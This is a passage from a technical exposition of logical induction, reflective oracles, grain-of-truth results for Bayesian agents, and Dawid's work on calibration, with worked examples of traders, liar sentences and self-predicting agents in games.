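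This trader changes abruptly from buying to selling, which the continuity rule forbids. A permitted trader might buy 10 × (0.8 − p) shares at price p, up to a maximum of one share, and sell when the result is negative.

| Price of χ | Abrupt trader | Smooth trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | buys 1 | buys 1 |
| 0.75 | buys 1 | buys 0.5 |
| 0.79 | buys 1 | buys 0.1 |
| 0.80 | sells 1 | does nothing |
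| 0.81 | sells 1 | sells 0.1 |
| 0.85 | sells 1 | sells 0.5 |

The smooth trader places an order at every price except 0.80. At that price the sentence is false and selling it would be profitable, but this trader sells nothing. A trader could shift its turning point to 0.799 to sell at 0.80, but the market could then set the price at 0.799, where that trader does nothing either. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity rule as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices. The reflection schema similarly gives up some precision by requiring certainty only about open intervals.

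The same idea works for many sentences at once. The prices of all the sentences that a strategy might trade today form a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence. A map from the cube to itself adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the strategy would buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding shares to prices is odd, but the map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged.

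At a fixed point, the trader buys a share only if its price is already $1 and sells one only if its price is already $0. Neither trade can make money, whichever sentences are true. Without continuity, a fixed point may not exist. For example, the abrupt trader's map has none because it sends every price below 0.8 to 1 and every other price to 0.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor from three subroutines, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

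MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. It may be unable to write down the exact fixed point, so on day n it searches lists of fractions for prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever is true. On day 5 this limit is about 3 cents. A price of 0.79 would meet it against the smooth trader, who would buy a tenth of a share and could earn at most 2.1 cents. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so the price can be at most about 0.0005 below 0.8 or 0.0001 above it. The limits for all days add up to $1, so the trader can never gain more than $1 in total.

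A logical inductor has to withstand infinitely many traders. TradingFirm combines them into one by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and letting the kth trader start on day k. Simply adding up their trades would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains. Budgeter prevents this by scaling down a trader's orders so that it can never plausibly lose more than b dollars. The firm runs a copy of trader k with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, each at a fraction 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of full size. The most it can lose on all of them together is

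Σ b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ = 2 dollars

where the sum is over all k and b.

Each day, TradingFirm produces its combined strategy and MarketMaker sets prices against it. The resulting market is a logical inductor because no trader can exploit it. If a trader did, its losses would be limited, so some budget would be large enough never to constrain it. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of the unlimited gains made by the copy of the trader with that budget, and could lose at most $2 on the other copies, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. This is impossible, since MarketMaker's prices keep the firm's gains to at most $1.

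### Patterns and calibration

If a trader can spot a pattern efficiently, the prices must eventually reflect it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. They do prove each single case, "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2", since one can run the program and check. The theorem prover may need far more than n days to prove the nth sentence, but in a logical inductor that sentence's price on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

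When traders can't find a pattern, prices settle near the frequencies. For example, if no efficient trader can predict certain very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents and stays near there until someone can calculate the digit.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in the limit. In a list of sentences that the theorem prover will eventually settle, some may get a probability near 80% on the day they come up. If infinitely many do, and the share of these that are true converges, it converges to a value near 80%.

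The share of true sentences may never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own unpredictable digit of π, and its sentences are all true if the digit is even and all false if it is odd. Before anyone can calculate the digit, 0.5 is the right credence for every sentence in the block. But each block contains about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is above 90% after a block of true ones and below 10% after a block of false ones. A reasoner that gives each sentence the right credence will therefore look badly calibrated most of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the share will keep returning to the right value.

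Calibration is also easy to achieve without using the evidence, as with the program that ignored the X-rays and gave every patient the base rate. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias. A critic may select sentences by any efficient rule, including one that looks at their prices. If the share of true sentences in the selection converges, the average price converges to the same value. If the share keeps fluctuating, the gap between it and the average price still shrinks to zero, provided that a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the next one is selected.

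### Knowing today's prices

The market is a computer program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices. "The price of φ on day n is above 0.7" is an ordinary sentence with a price of its own. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n. The introspection theorem covers any sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can list efficiently, with bounds aₙ and bₙ for each one and margins δₙ that shrink to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

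- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.8 and the margin has shrunk to 0.01. If the price of φₙ is 0.7, the inductor is almost certain that the price is between the bounds, and if it is 0.85, the inductor is almost certain that it isn't. If the price is 0.795, which is within the margin of 0.8, the theorem gives no guarantee. Under the reflection schema, a system is completely certain of every true statement of this type, but no program can compute its credences. A logical inductor is computable, but it is only almost certain, and only after it has had time to learn the pattern.

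The liar falls within the margin. For any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a sentence that the axioms prove equivalent to Pₙ(χₙ) < p. The theorem on paradox resistance is that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p

as n grows. For p = 0.8, the price on day n is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. If it fell below 0.8 noticeably more than 80% of the time, traders would profit by buying, and if noticeably less, by selling. So the share of days on which it is below keeps returning to 80%, and settles there if it settles at all. Once day n is over, χₙ is a fact about a past calculation, and its price eventually moves to 0 or 1.

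Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking you, "How likely is it that at 10 tomorrow morning you will give this claim a probability below 80%?" Becoming confident that the claim is true gives you a reason to doubt it, and becoming confident that it is false gives you a reason to believe it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

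The inductor can also estimate quantities, including its own prices. Write Eₙ[X] for its estimate on day n of a quantity X between 0 and 1. It is the average of the prices of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". The obvious alternative is to multiply each possible value by its probability and add up the results. But an inductor that has not yet learned that X has only one value may give several values high probabilities, and the sum could then exceed 1. With ≈ meaning that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows, the theorem on expectations of probabilities is

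Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ["Pₙ(φₙ)"]

The inductor's estimate of its own price is therefore right on average. As the previous section showed, a system can meet this condition while considering only values far from the true one. The introspection theorem rules this out once its margins and errors are small. The inductor then remains unsure only whether its price for the liar sentence is slightly below or slightly above 0.8.

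### Trusting later prices

Let m be a day later than n, chosen by a rule that is not too hard to compute, such as m = n + 1 or m = 2ⁿ. The theorem of no expected net update is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ["Pₘ(φₙ)"]

This is the expectation form of van Fraassen's Reflection, for a reasoner whose credences change because it calculates more. A trade shows why it should hold. Suppose a sentence costs 50 cents today, and the market's estimate of tomorrow's price is 60 cents. A trader can buy the sentence for 50 cents and sell, for 60 cents, a promise to pay whatever the sentence costs tomorrow. Tomorrow it sells the sentence and uses the money to keep the promise, so it makes 10 cents whatever tomorrow's price is.

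A reasoner can be right on average and still distrust particular later prices. It might suspect that those near 95 cents will be too high and those near 5 cents too low. The self-trust theorem rules out much of this distrust. Roughly, the inductor's credence in φ today, given that φ will later have a price above p, is at least p, even if it now considers φ unlikely.

A sharp threshold would make this false. Let ψₙ be the sentence "on day m, the price of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the price on day m is 0.5 or more, ψₙ is false, so an inductor that has learned the pattern gives ψₙ a conditional credence near 0 given such a price. A rule requiring that credence to be at least 0.5 would make the inductor ignore something it can prove.

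Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp threshold with a weight w. It is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if the later price is above p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The exact theorem is

Eₙ[φₙ × w] ≳ p × Eₙ[w]

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. The threshold p and the width δ may vary from day to day.

The price of ψₙ on day m will be extremely close to 0.5. If the threshold is 0.49 and the band is 0.005 wide, the later price will be above 0.495 whichever side of 0.5 it falls on, so w is 1 and gives no information about whether ψₙ is true. The inductor's credence stays at about 0.5, which is more than 0.49. If the threshold is 0.5 itself, the later price can exceed it only by a tiny fraction of δ. The weight is then almost 0 in every case, so both sides of the theorem's inequality are almost 0 and it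 holds trivially. The inductor can still expect to do better than its later self on the paradox, but only by supposing something about the later price that no trader could detect.

This trust depends on a favourable setting. The later prices come from the same program after it has seen more theorems and had more time to compute. Nothing in this setting corresponds to the drug or the lost memories in the counterexamples to van Fraassen's Reflection principle.

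### Trusting the axioms

By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it is consistent. A logical inductor that learns from its theorems can still become confident that no proof up to a given length leads to a contradiction. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and on day n consider the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols". If the axioms are consistent, the price of this sentence approaches $1 as n grows. Each such sentence can be proved by checking every proof up to the given length, but this is another pattern that the market learns long before anyone could do the checking.

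Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this result is unimpressive on its own, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone refuted it would do as well. But if a program can efficiently list theories that are all inconsistent, a logical inductor's price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n approaches $1, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

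The price of the general statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent does not approach $1. If it did, the price of "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" would fall towards zero. A trader could then buy one share of the second sentence for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for at most $1 in total. The axioms cannot refute this sentence, so on every day some plausible labelling makes it true and each share worth $1. The trader's plausible wealth would therefore grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this property non-dogmatism. It applies to every sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

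If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the trader in this argument is never paid, so a critic could object that the criterion forces the inductor to keep a doubt it could drop without ever losing money. Garrabrant and colleagues have a reason to keep the doubt. Because no consistent possibility has a limiting price of zero, the prices can be conditioned on any new axiom compatible with the old ones, and the result is again a logical inductor. Their theorems don't determine how large the remaining doubt is, and the limiting price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" need not be high.

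### How little the theorems guarantee on any one day

All these guarantees concern the long run. If someone replaced every price on the first million days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a million days. So the criterion guarantees nothing about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. Likewise, the introspection theorem guarantees that the errors εₙ shrink, but gives no day by which they are small.

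No program can calculate, for every sentence and every price level below $1, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if it were a theorem. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, which no program can do. We could search for a proof of a sentence while checking its price after the day calculated for each of a series of levels approaching $1. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below $1, so it eventually fails one of the price checks.

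The algorithm is also far too slow to run. MarketMaker tries lists of prices by brute force, Budgeter checks every plausible labelling of the sentences involved, and the number of traders grows every day. Users also cannot direct the inductor to focus on a particular conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) add that the way it updates its credences is not very transparent.

Garrabrant and colleagues defend the theory by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but machine learning now commonly uses its basic idea of combining many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing a small version of their own method, with very fast traders in a limited subject and standard optimisation to find approximate prices.

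### Smaller traders and other programs

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies the idea of a limited trader to language models. Its traders are limited to bets that combine only a few statements, such as a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. Against models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such bets guaranteed profits of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

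Dragonevskiy traces part of the problem to training models to imitate text. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and the two write in different styles. A perfect imitator might give the claim a probability of 0.6 when asked in one style and 0.4 when asked in the other. If it traded at those prices, a trader could buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, sell it back for 60, and keep the difference whether or not the claim is true. The imitator predicts the text correctly, because style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style isn't evidence about whether the claim is true.

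Training a model against such a trader cut the trader's profits from negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative credences. Adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented this. A 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent but also almost completely confident on most questions, so part of its apparent success was overconfidence. Any test that checks only whether prices are coherent carries this risk. A logical inductor avoids it in the long run because its theorem prover keeps settling sentences, and traders profit from prices that turn out wrong.

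Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence but do not train models to reduce it. They ask models for the probabilities of related events in stock-market data, then calculate the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee. Irrelevant details in the question could increase that profit tenfold. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) develops similar tests and relates them to logical induction, which also defines coherence as the absence of a profitable strategy. These tests can be run without waiting for the events to happen. However, they examine a model's answers at only one time, so the theorems about introspection and self-trust do not extend to models that pass.

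Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a use closer to the original theory. Two programs that can read each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. Against an unfamiliar program, an agent may have to act before it finds a proof either way. A logical inductor could meanwhile assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as new theorems are proved. The agent would still need a way to choose its move, because a logical inductor does not choose actions. If the opponent's move depends on what the agent will do, the agent also needs to predict its own choice before making it.

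## Agents that predict their own actions: reflective oracles

In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has a copy of the other's code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this case to show that the programs cannot both predict each other. If the first is going to show heads and the second can predict this, the second will show tails. But if the first can predict that, it will show tails too, so it was never going to show heads. The same reasoning rules out tails. If each program tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever.

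Each program has to predict itself in order to predict its opponent, because the opponent's move depends on the program's own move. No method of self-prediction can be certain and correct for every program, since a program could use the method to predict its own action and then do something different. So an agent that models a world containing itself has to treat its own next action as uncertain.

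An agent also needs to be uncertain about its own actions in order to choose between them. An action's expected payoff is conditional on taking the action, so it is undefined if the agent gives that action probability zero. This is why the agent in an earlier section that was certain it would choose option B could expect almost anything from option A. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires an agent's beliefs to contain a "grain of uncertainty", which means they assign positive probability to every finite sequence of actions and observations.

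### Why a universal learner leaves itself out

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each. After every observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability its hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In Solomonoff's theory, the list contains every program that prints bits, and shorter programs get more prior weight.

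Such a learner cannot be a program. If it were, someone could write a second program that runs the learner, finds which bit it gives the higher probability, and prints the other one. This second program would be on the list too, but the learner would never give the program's actual next bit more than an even chance, however long it watched. A learner that succeeds on every program must therefore be able to compute more than any program can.

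Making the learner more powerful only moves the problem up a level. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Solomonoff's method needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever finish, because the learner must keep predicting even if one of its hypotheses runs forever. But a halting oracle covers only programs that do not use it, so it does not cover the learner itself.

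The same gap affects AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff's method and plans actions to maximise expected reward. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so they do not include an environment that contains another AIXI.

### An oracle for machines that consult it

Fallenstein and colleagues replace the halting oracle with one that covers its own users. Their machines can flip coins and consult an oracle O, whose answers may also be random. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. For machines that always finish with 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if

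- O(M, p) is certain to return 1 whenever M outputs 1 with probability above p
- O(M, p) is certain to return 0 whenever M outputs 1 with probability below p

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 1 with any fixed probability, independently on each call. M may consult the same oracle, and can even ask about itself, because a machine can obtain its own code by a trick similar to the diagonal lemma.

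A few queries to the oracle give a close estimate of a machine's output probability. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the oracle returns 1 for p = 0.5, 0 for 0.75, 1 for 0.625 and 1 for 0.6875, so the probability is between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further query halves the interval. A machine can find its own output probability this way to any precision but never exactly, which is also the limit of the reflection schema.

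Now let M ask whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle indicates:

M = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

| Chance that O returns 1 | Chance that M outputs 1 | What O must return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, always |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1, always |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0, always |
| 1 | 0 | 0, always |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this query by flipping a fair coin. The correct answer is no, because 1/2 is not above 1/2, so the oracle is wrong half the time, but the definition allows errors on this question. If M asks about 0.8 instead, the oracle must return 1 with probability 0.2, and M outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for the corresponding liar sentence also approaches 0.8, but the inductor outputs a definite price each day, whereas M's output is random.

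The machine M = O(M, 1/2), which outputs whatever the oracle predicts it will output, is the counterpart of a truth-teller sentence. It can output 1 always, never, or half the time without contradiction, depending on which reflective oracle it consults.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle amounts to a list of numbers q(M, p), the chance of returning 1 on each query. Fallenstein and colleagues add a second list, v(M), for the chance that each machine outputs 1, and define a way to revise both lists together:

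1. The new q(M, p) is 1 if v(M) is above p, 0 if v(M) is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. The new v(M) comes from running M for one step and treating the result as a new machine. If the step is a coin flip, v(M) is the average of the values for the two machines that could result. If the step consults the oracle, q supplies the weights for the average. If M has finished, v(M) is its output.

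A reflective oracle is a pair of lists that this revision can leave unchanged. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists.

Some machines may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The conditions then require only that v(M) be between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs. This gives every machine a complete set of predictions, which Solomonoff's learner needed a halting oracle to get.

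The proof gives no way to find the oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which settled an earlier doubt about whether any formula of arithmetic could define one. As with the self-reflective assignment in an earlier section, a program can approach the probabilities of such an oracle, but nobody can tell how close its latest guesses are.

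### From predictions to choices

The oracle can also choose an action. Suppose an agent has two options, and rescale its utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine E that simulates the consequences of each option and outputs 1 with probability

(expected utility of option 1 − expected utility of option 0 + 1) ÷ 2

If option 1 has expected utility 0.6 and the other option has 0.5, E outputs 1 with probability 0.55. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes option 1 if the oracle returns 1. If the options are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent loses no expected utility.

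When two such agents play Matching Pennies, each agent's simulation includes the other agent, but that agent's whole decision is a single call to the oracle, so the simulations always finish. The only consistent result is that both show heads half the time. In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers meet on a narrow road and each wants to keep to the same side as the other, both keep left under one oracle and right under another.

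### The grain of truth

These agents know each other's programs, whereas in 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who have to learn each other's strategies by playing the same game repeatedly. They proved that the players come to predict each other, and eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium, if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

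The condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. Suppose each player has a list of strategies the other might be using and calculates the best response to it. If the first player's best response is missing from the second player's list, adding it changes the second player's beliefs. That may change the second player's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

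*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round and defects from then on, or defects forever as soon as anyone else defects. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. However, theorists had proved several impossibility results for large classes.

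Leike and colleagues found a large class, consisting of every strategy that a machine with a reflective oracle can follow. It includes all computable strategies, and it also includes the best responses to beliefs about the class, because the oracle can compare the values of actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, shows that a Bayesian agent with this class of hypotheses keeps a grain of truth even among other Bayesian agents of equal power.

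In one of the impossibility results, Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered games like Matching Pennies with a tiny random amount added to every payoff. A rational player randomises only if its two actions have exactly equal expected values, and after such a change they almost never do. The players therefore act predictably, and either they fail to learn to predict each other or they pass up a chance to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. The oracle can also assign the missing probability of non-halting machines so that the two actions' expected values are exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but the players' randomness then depends on exact ties that the shared oracle creates.

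The 2016 paper concentrated on players who do not know which game they are playing. A purely Bayesian player may not explore such a game because it considers exploration too dangerous. The paper therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply a proof for purely Bayesian players in known repeated games.

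### Agents with a model of themselves

AIXI must search every possible sequence of future actions. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this search with self-prediction. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another, its self-model, about its own strategy. At each step it considers only its next action and uses the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards. Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, so as these improvements enter the agent's history, the self-model learns to predict more of them.

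Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's on two assumptions. The first is that the agent's own strategy is among its hypotheses about itself. They did not prove this for any class of strategies, but Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a class for which it holds. The second assumption limits how much worse the self-model's plans may become after an unusual action. Catt and colleagues conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses would satisfy this, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed a computable environment and a version of Solomonoff's prior for which the agent never settles on the strategy that is best by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth and can therefore learn to predict itself correctly.

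Meulemans and colleagues go further by combining the two sets of hypotheses. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. With h for the history so far, w(λ | h) for the current weight of universe λ, and a for an action, the agent's prediction of its own next action is

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h)

where the sum is over all universes. After acting, the agent treats its action as evidence and gives more weight to universes that made the action likely. It then updates on what it observes.

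An action can therefore change the agent's beliefs about everyone else. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that may be a copy of it. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two where they differ. If it supposes that it cooperates, the probability that its opponent also cooperates is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and its expected score is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it supposes that it defects, that probability is 0.2, and its expected score is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that treated its own action and its opponent's as independent would defect, because it would give the opponent's cooperation a probability of 0.5 in either case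 and expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues based their agents on causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, and cooperating does not cause the opponent to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent inside the universe it models does not intervene from outside, so it should consider what its choice indicates about similar agents.

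### When self-prediction converges

For these agents, a grain of truth means that the true universe, including the agent itself, has positive weight w in the mixture. The mixture therefore always gives the actual history at least w times the probability that the true universe gives it. If the mixture's predictions stayed wrong, its probability for the history would eventually fall below this bound. Meulemans and colleagues use a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins to conclude that the agent's predictions about the whole future, including its own actions, almost surely converge to those of the true universe. The total prediction loss is at most log₂(1/w), so if the true universe has weight 1/1024, the loss is at most ten bits.

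Unlike in ordinary learning, the truth here depends on the learner's prior, because a different prior would lead the agent to act differently, and its actions are part of the universe it is trying to predict. The true universe must still be among the agent's hypotheses. A reflective oracle achieves this for these agents too, but Meulemans and colleagues also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a mixture of machines that can all consult an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that it exists by another fixed-point argument, but do not know whether there is only one for each prior.

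| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of a particular machine | The mixture's next bit after a given history |
| Machines that never finish | The oracle fills in the missing probability | The missing probability adds nothing to the mixture |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Queries for each action | Unlimited | Limited |
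| Planning | Can look infinitely far ahead | Looks a finite distance ahead |

With a reflective oracle, agents that plan infinitely far ahead converge to an approximate equilibrium in which each acts nearly optimally according to its own beliefs. Agents that use the inductor also converge to such an equilibrium if they look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time. This equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because an agent may have false beliefs about actions it never takes.

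### Correct about itself, wrong about its options

Suppose an agent always takes the left-hand path because it believes that agents that take the right-hand path live in universes where nothing good ever happens again. Every day it correctly predicts that it will go left and what it will find there. Since it never goes right, it never gets evidence against this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic strategy the best response in any deterministic environment. Thompson sampling would eventually make the agent try the right-hand path, but random exploration can also permanently disable an agent.

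This agent is right about its own state, like the diagnostic program that correctly reports its 70%. That does not show how far to trust it, because correct forecasts about the left-hand path are little evidence that its forecasts about the right-hand path are correct. The weights w represent uncertainty about which universe on the list is the true one, but none of them is the probability that the true universe is missing from the list. If it is missing, the convergence theorem no longer applies.

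### How far these agents are from a computer

Reflective answers are computable for a small enough set of queries. Fallenstein and colleagues consider n queries about machines that consult the oracle at most B times each, and only about queries in the same set. They turn the queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. For example, ten queries about machines that each consult the oracle at most three times become a 70-player game, which any general method for finding equilibria could in principle solve.

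The universal agents need answers about every machine, and no program can provide them all. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a program can approximate a limit-computable oracle as closely as one likes, but an agent acting on the current guess would not know how wrong that guess was. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how quickly the benefits would then disappear.

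All the agents must also share one oracle. If one driver on the narrow road used the oracle that picks left and the other the one that picks right, each would mispredict the other and they would collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players, though they consider it reasonable for a single agent's models of itself and its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues call the agreement between their agents "precomputed" because the fixed point exists before the agents meet.

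They suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents would be a practical counterpart. It would predict without simulating any agent, so it could not get caught in an endless loop. It is an open problem whether ordinary training can make such a network approximate Bayesian prediction from a prior that favours simple universes.

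## Calibration when the forecast changes the outcome

The true hypothesis may be missing from a learner's list, so anyone who relies on its probabilities would like a guarantee that they will be calibrated whatever happens. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves only that a coherent forecaster who learns from each outcome is certain, in its own opinion, of being calibrated in the long run. For every rule that computes forecasts from the record so far, there are sequences of outcomes on which the forecasts are not calibrated.

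### A forecaster's certainty about its own record

Dawid's forecaster starts with coherent credences about all future weather. Each evening it learns whether it rained, updates, and announces a probability of rain for the next day. An inspector chooses which days to check, using any rule that depends only on what is known the day before. That includes the forecast, so the inspector could check only days with a forecast near 30%. If the inspector never stops checking days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the claim that the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency of rain on the checked days shrinks to zero.

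The proof treats the errors as winnings from fair bets. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecast is the forecaster's expectation of this number, so the forecaster expects the outcome minus the forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. Over n checked days, the average error then has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 days and 0.005 after 10,000.

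No evidence can reduce this confidence. Suppose that each day the forecaster names the temperature it considers the next day's maximum equally likely to exceed or fall below. By its own credences, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin. Even if the maximum has exceeded the named temperature on 80% of the last thousand days, the forecaster must still give probability 1/2 to the same result tomorrow.

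Dawid's forecaster also cannot correct itself as Roush's eyewitness did when she lowered her confidence from 95% to 70%. She learned about her reliability after forming her credence, but the forecaster already knew its whole record when it formed today's credence. If it then adjusted that credence, it would give one event two probabilities on the same evidence. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that without such feedback on past outcomes, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent.

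The theorem troubled Dawid because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know it. Dawid advised treating one's own credences as a hospital would treat a diagnostic program, using them while they seem to work and replacing them if their record goes badly wrong, even though replacing them is incoherent. Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the paper, thought the theorem was reasonable but that no human could meet its assumptions. A person would need to decide in advance how to respond to every future discovery, including new theories of meteorology.

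### Weather that defeats every rule

Dawid doubted that any coherent set of credences would be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) did, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. Oakes made each day's chance of rain a function of the forecast, chosen so that the chance never equals the forecast. On days with a forecast of 30%, for example, the long-run frequency of rain is not 30%.

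A simpler adversary, which Dawid described in the same year, makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. If the forecaster is deterministic, the record determines today's forecast, so the adversary can compute it by running the same program.

| Forecast | Weather on those days | Frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Always rain | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.49 | Always rain | 1 | 0.51 |
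| 0.50 | Always dry | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | Always dry | 0 | 0.90 |

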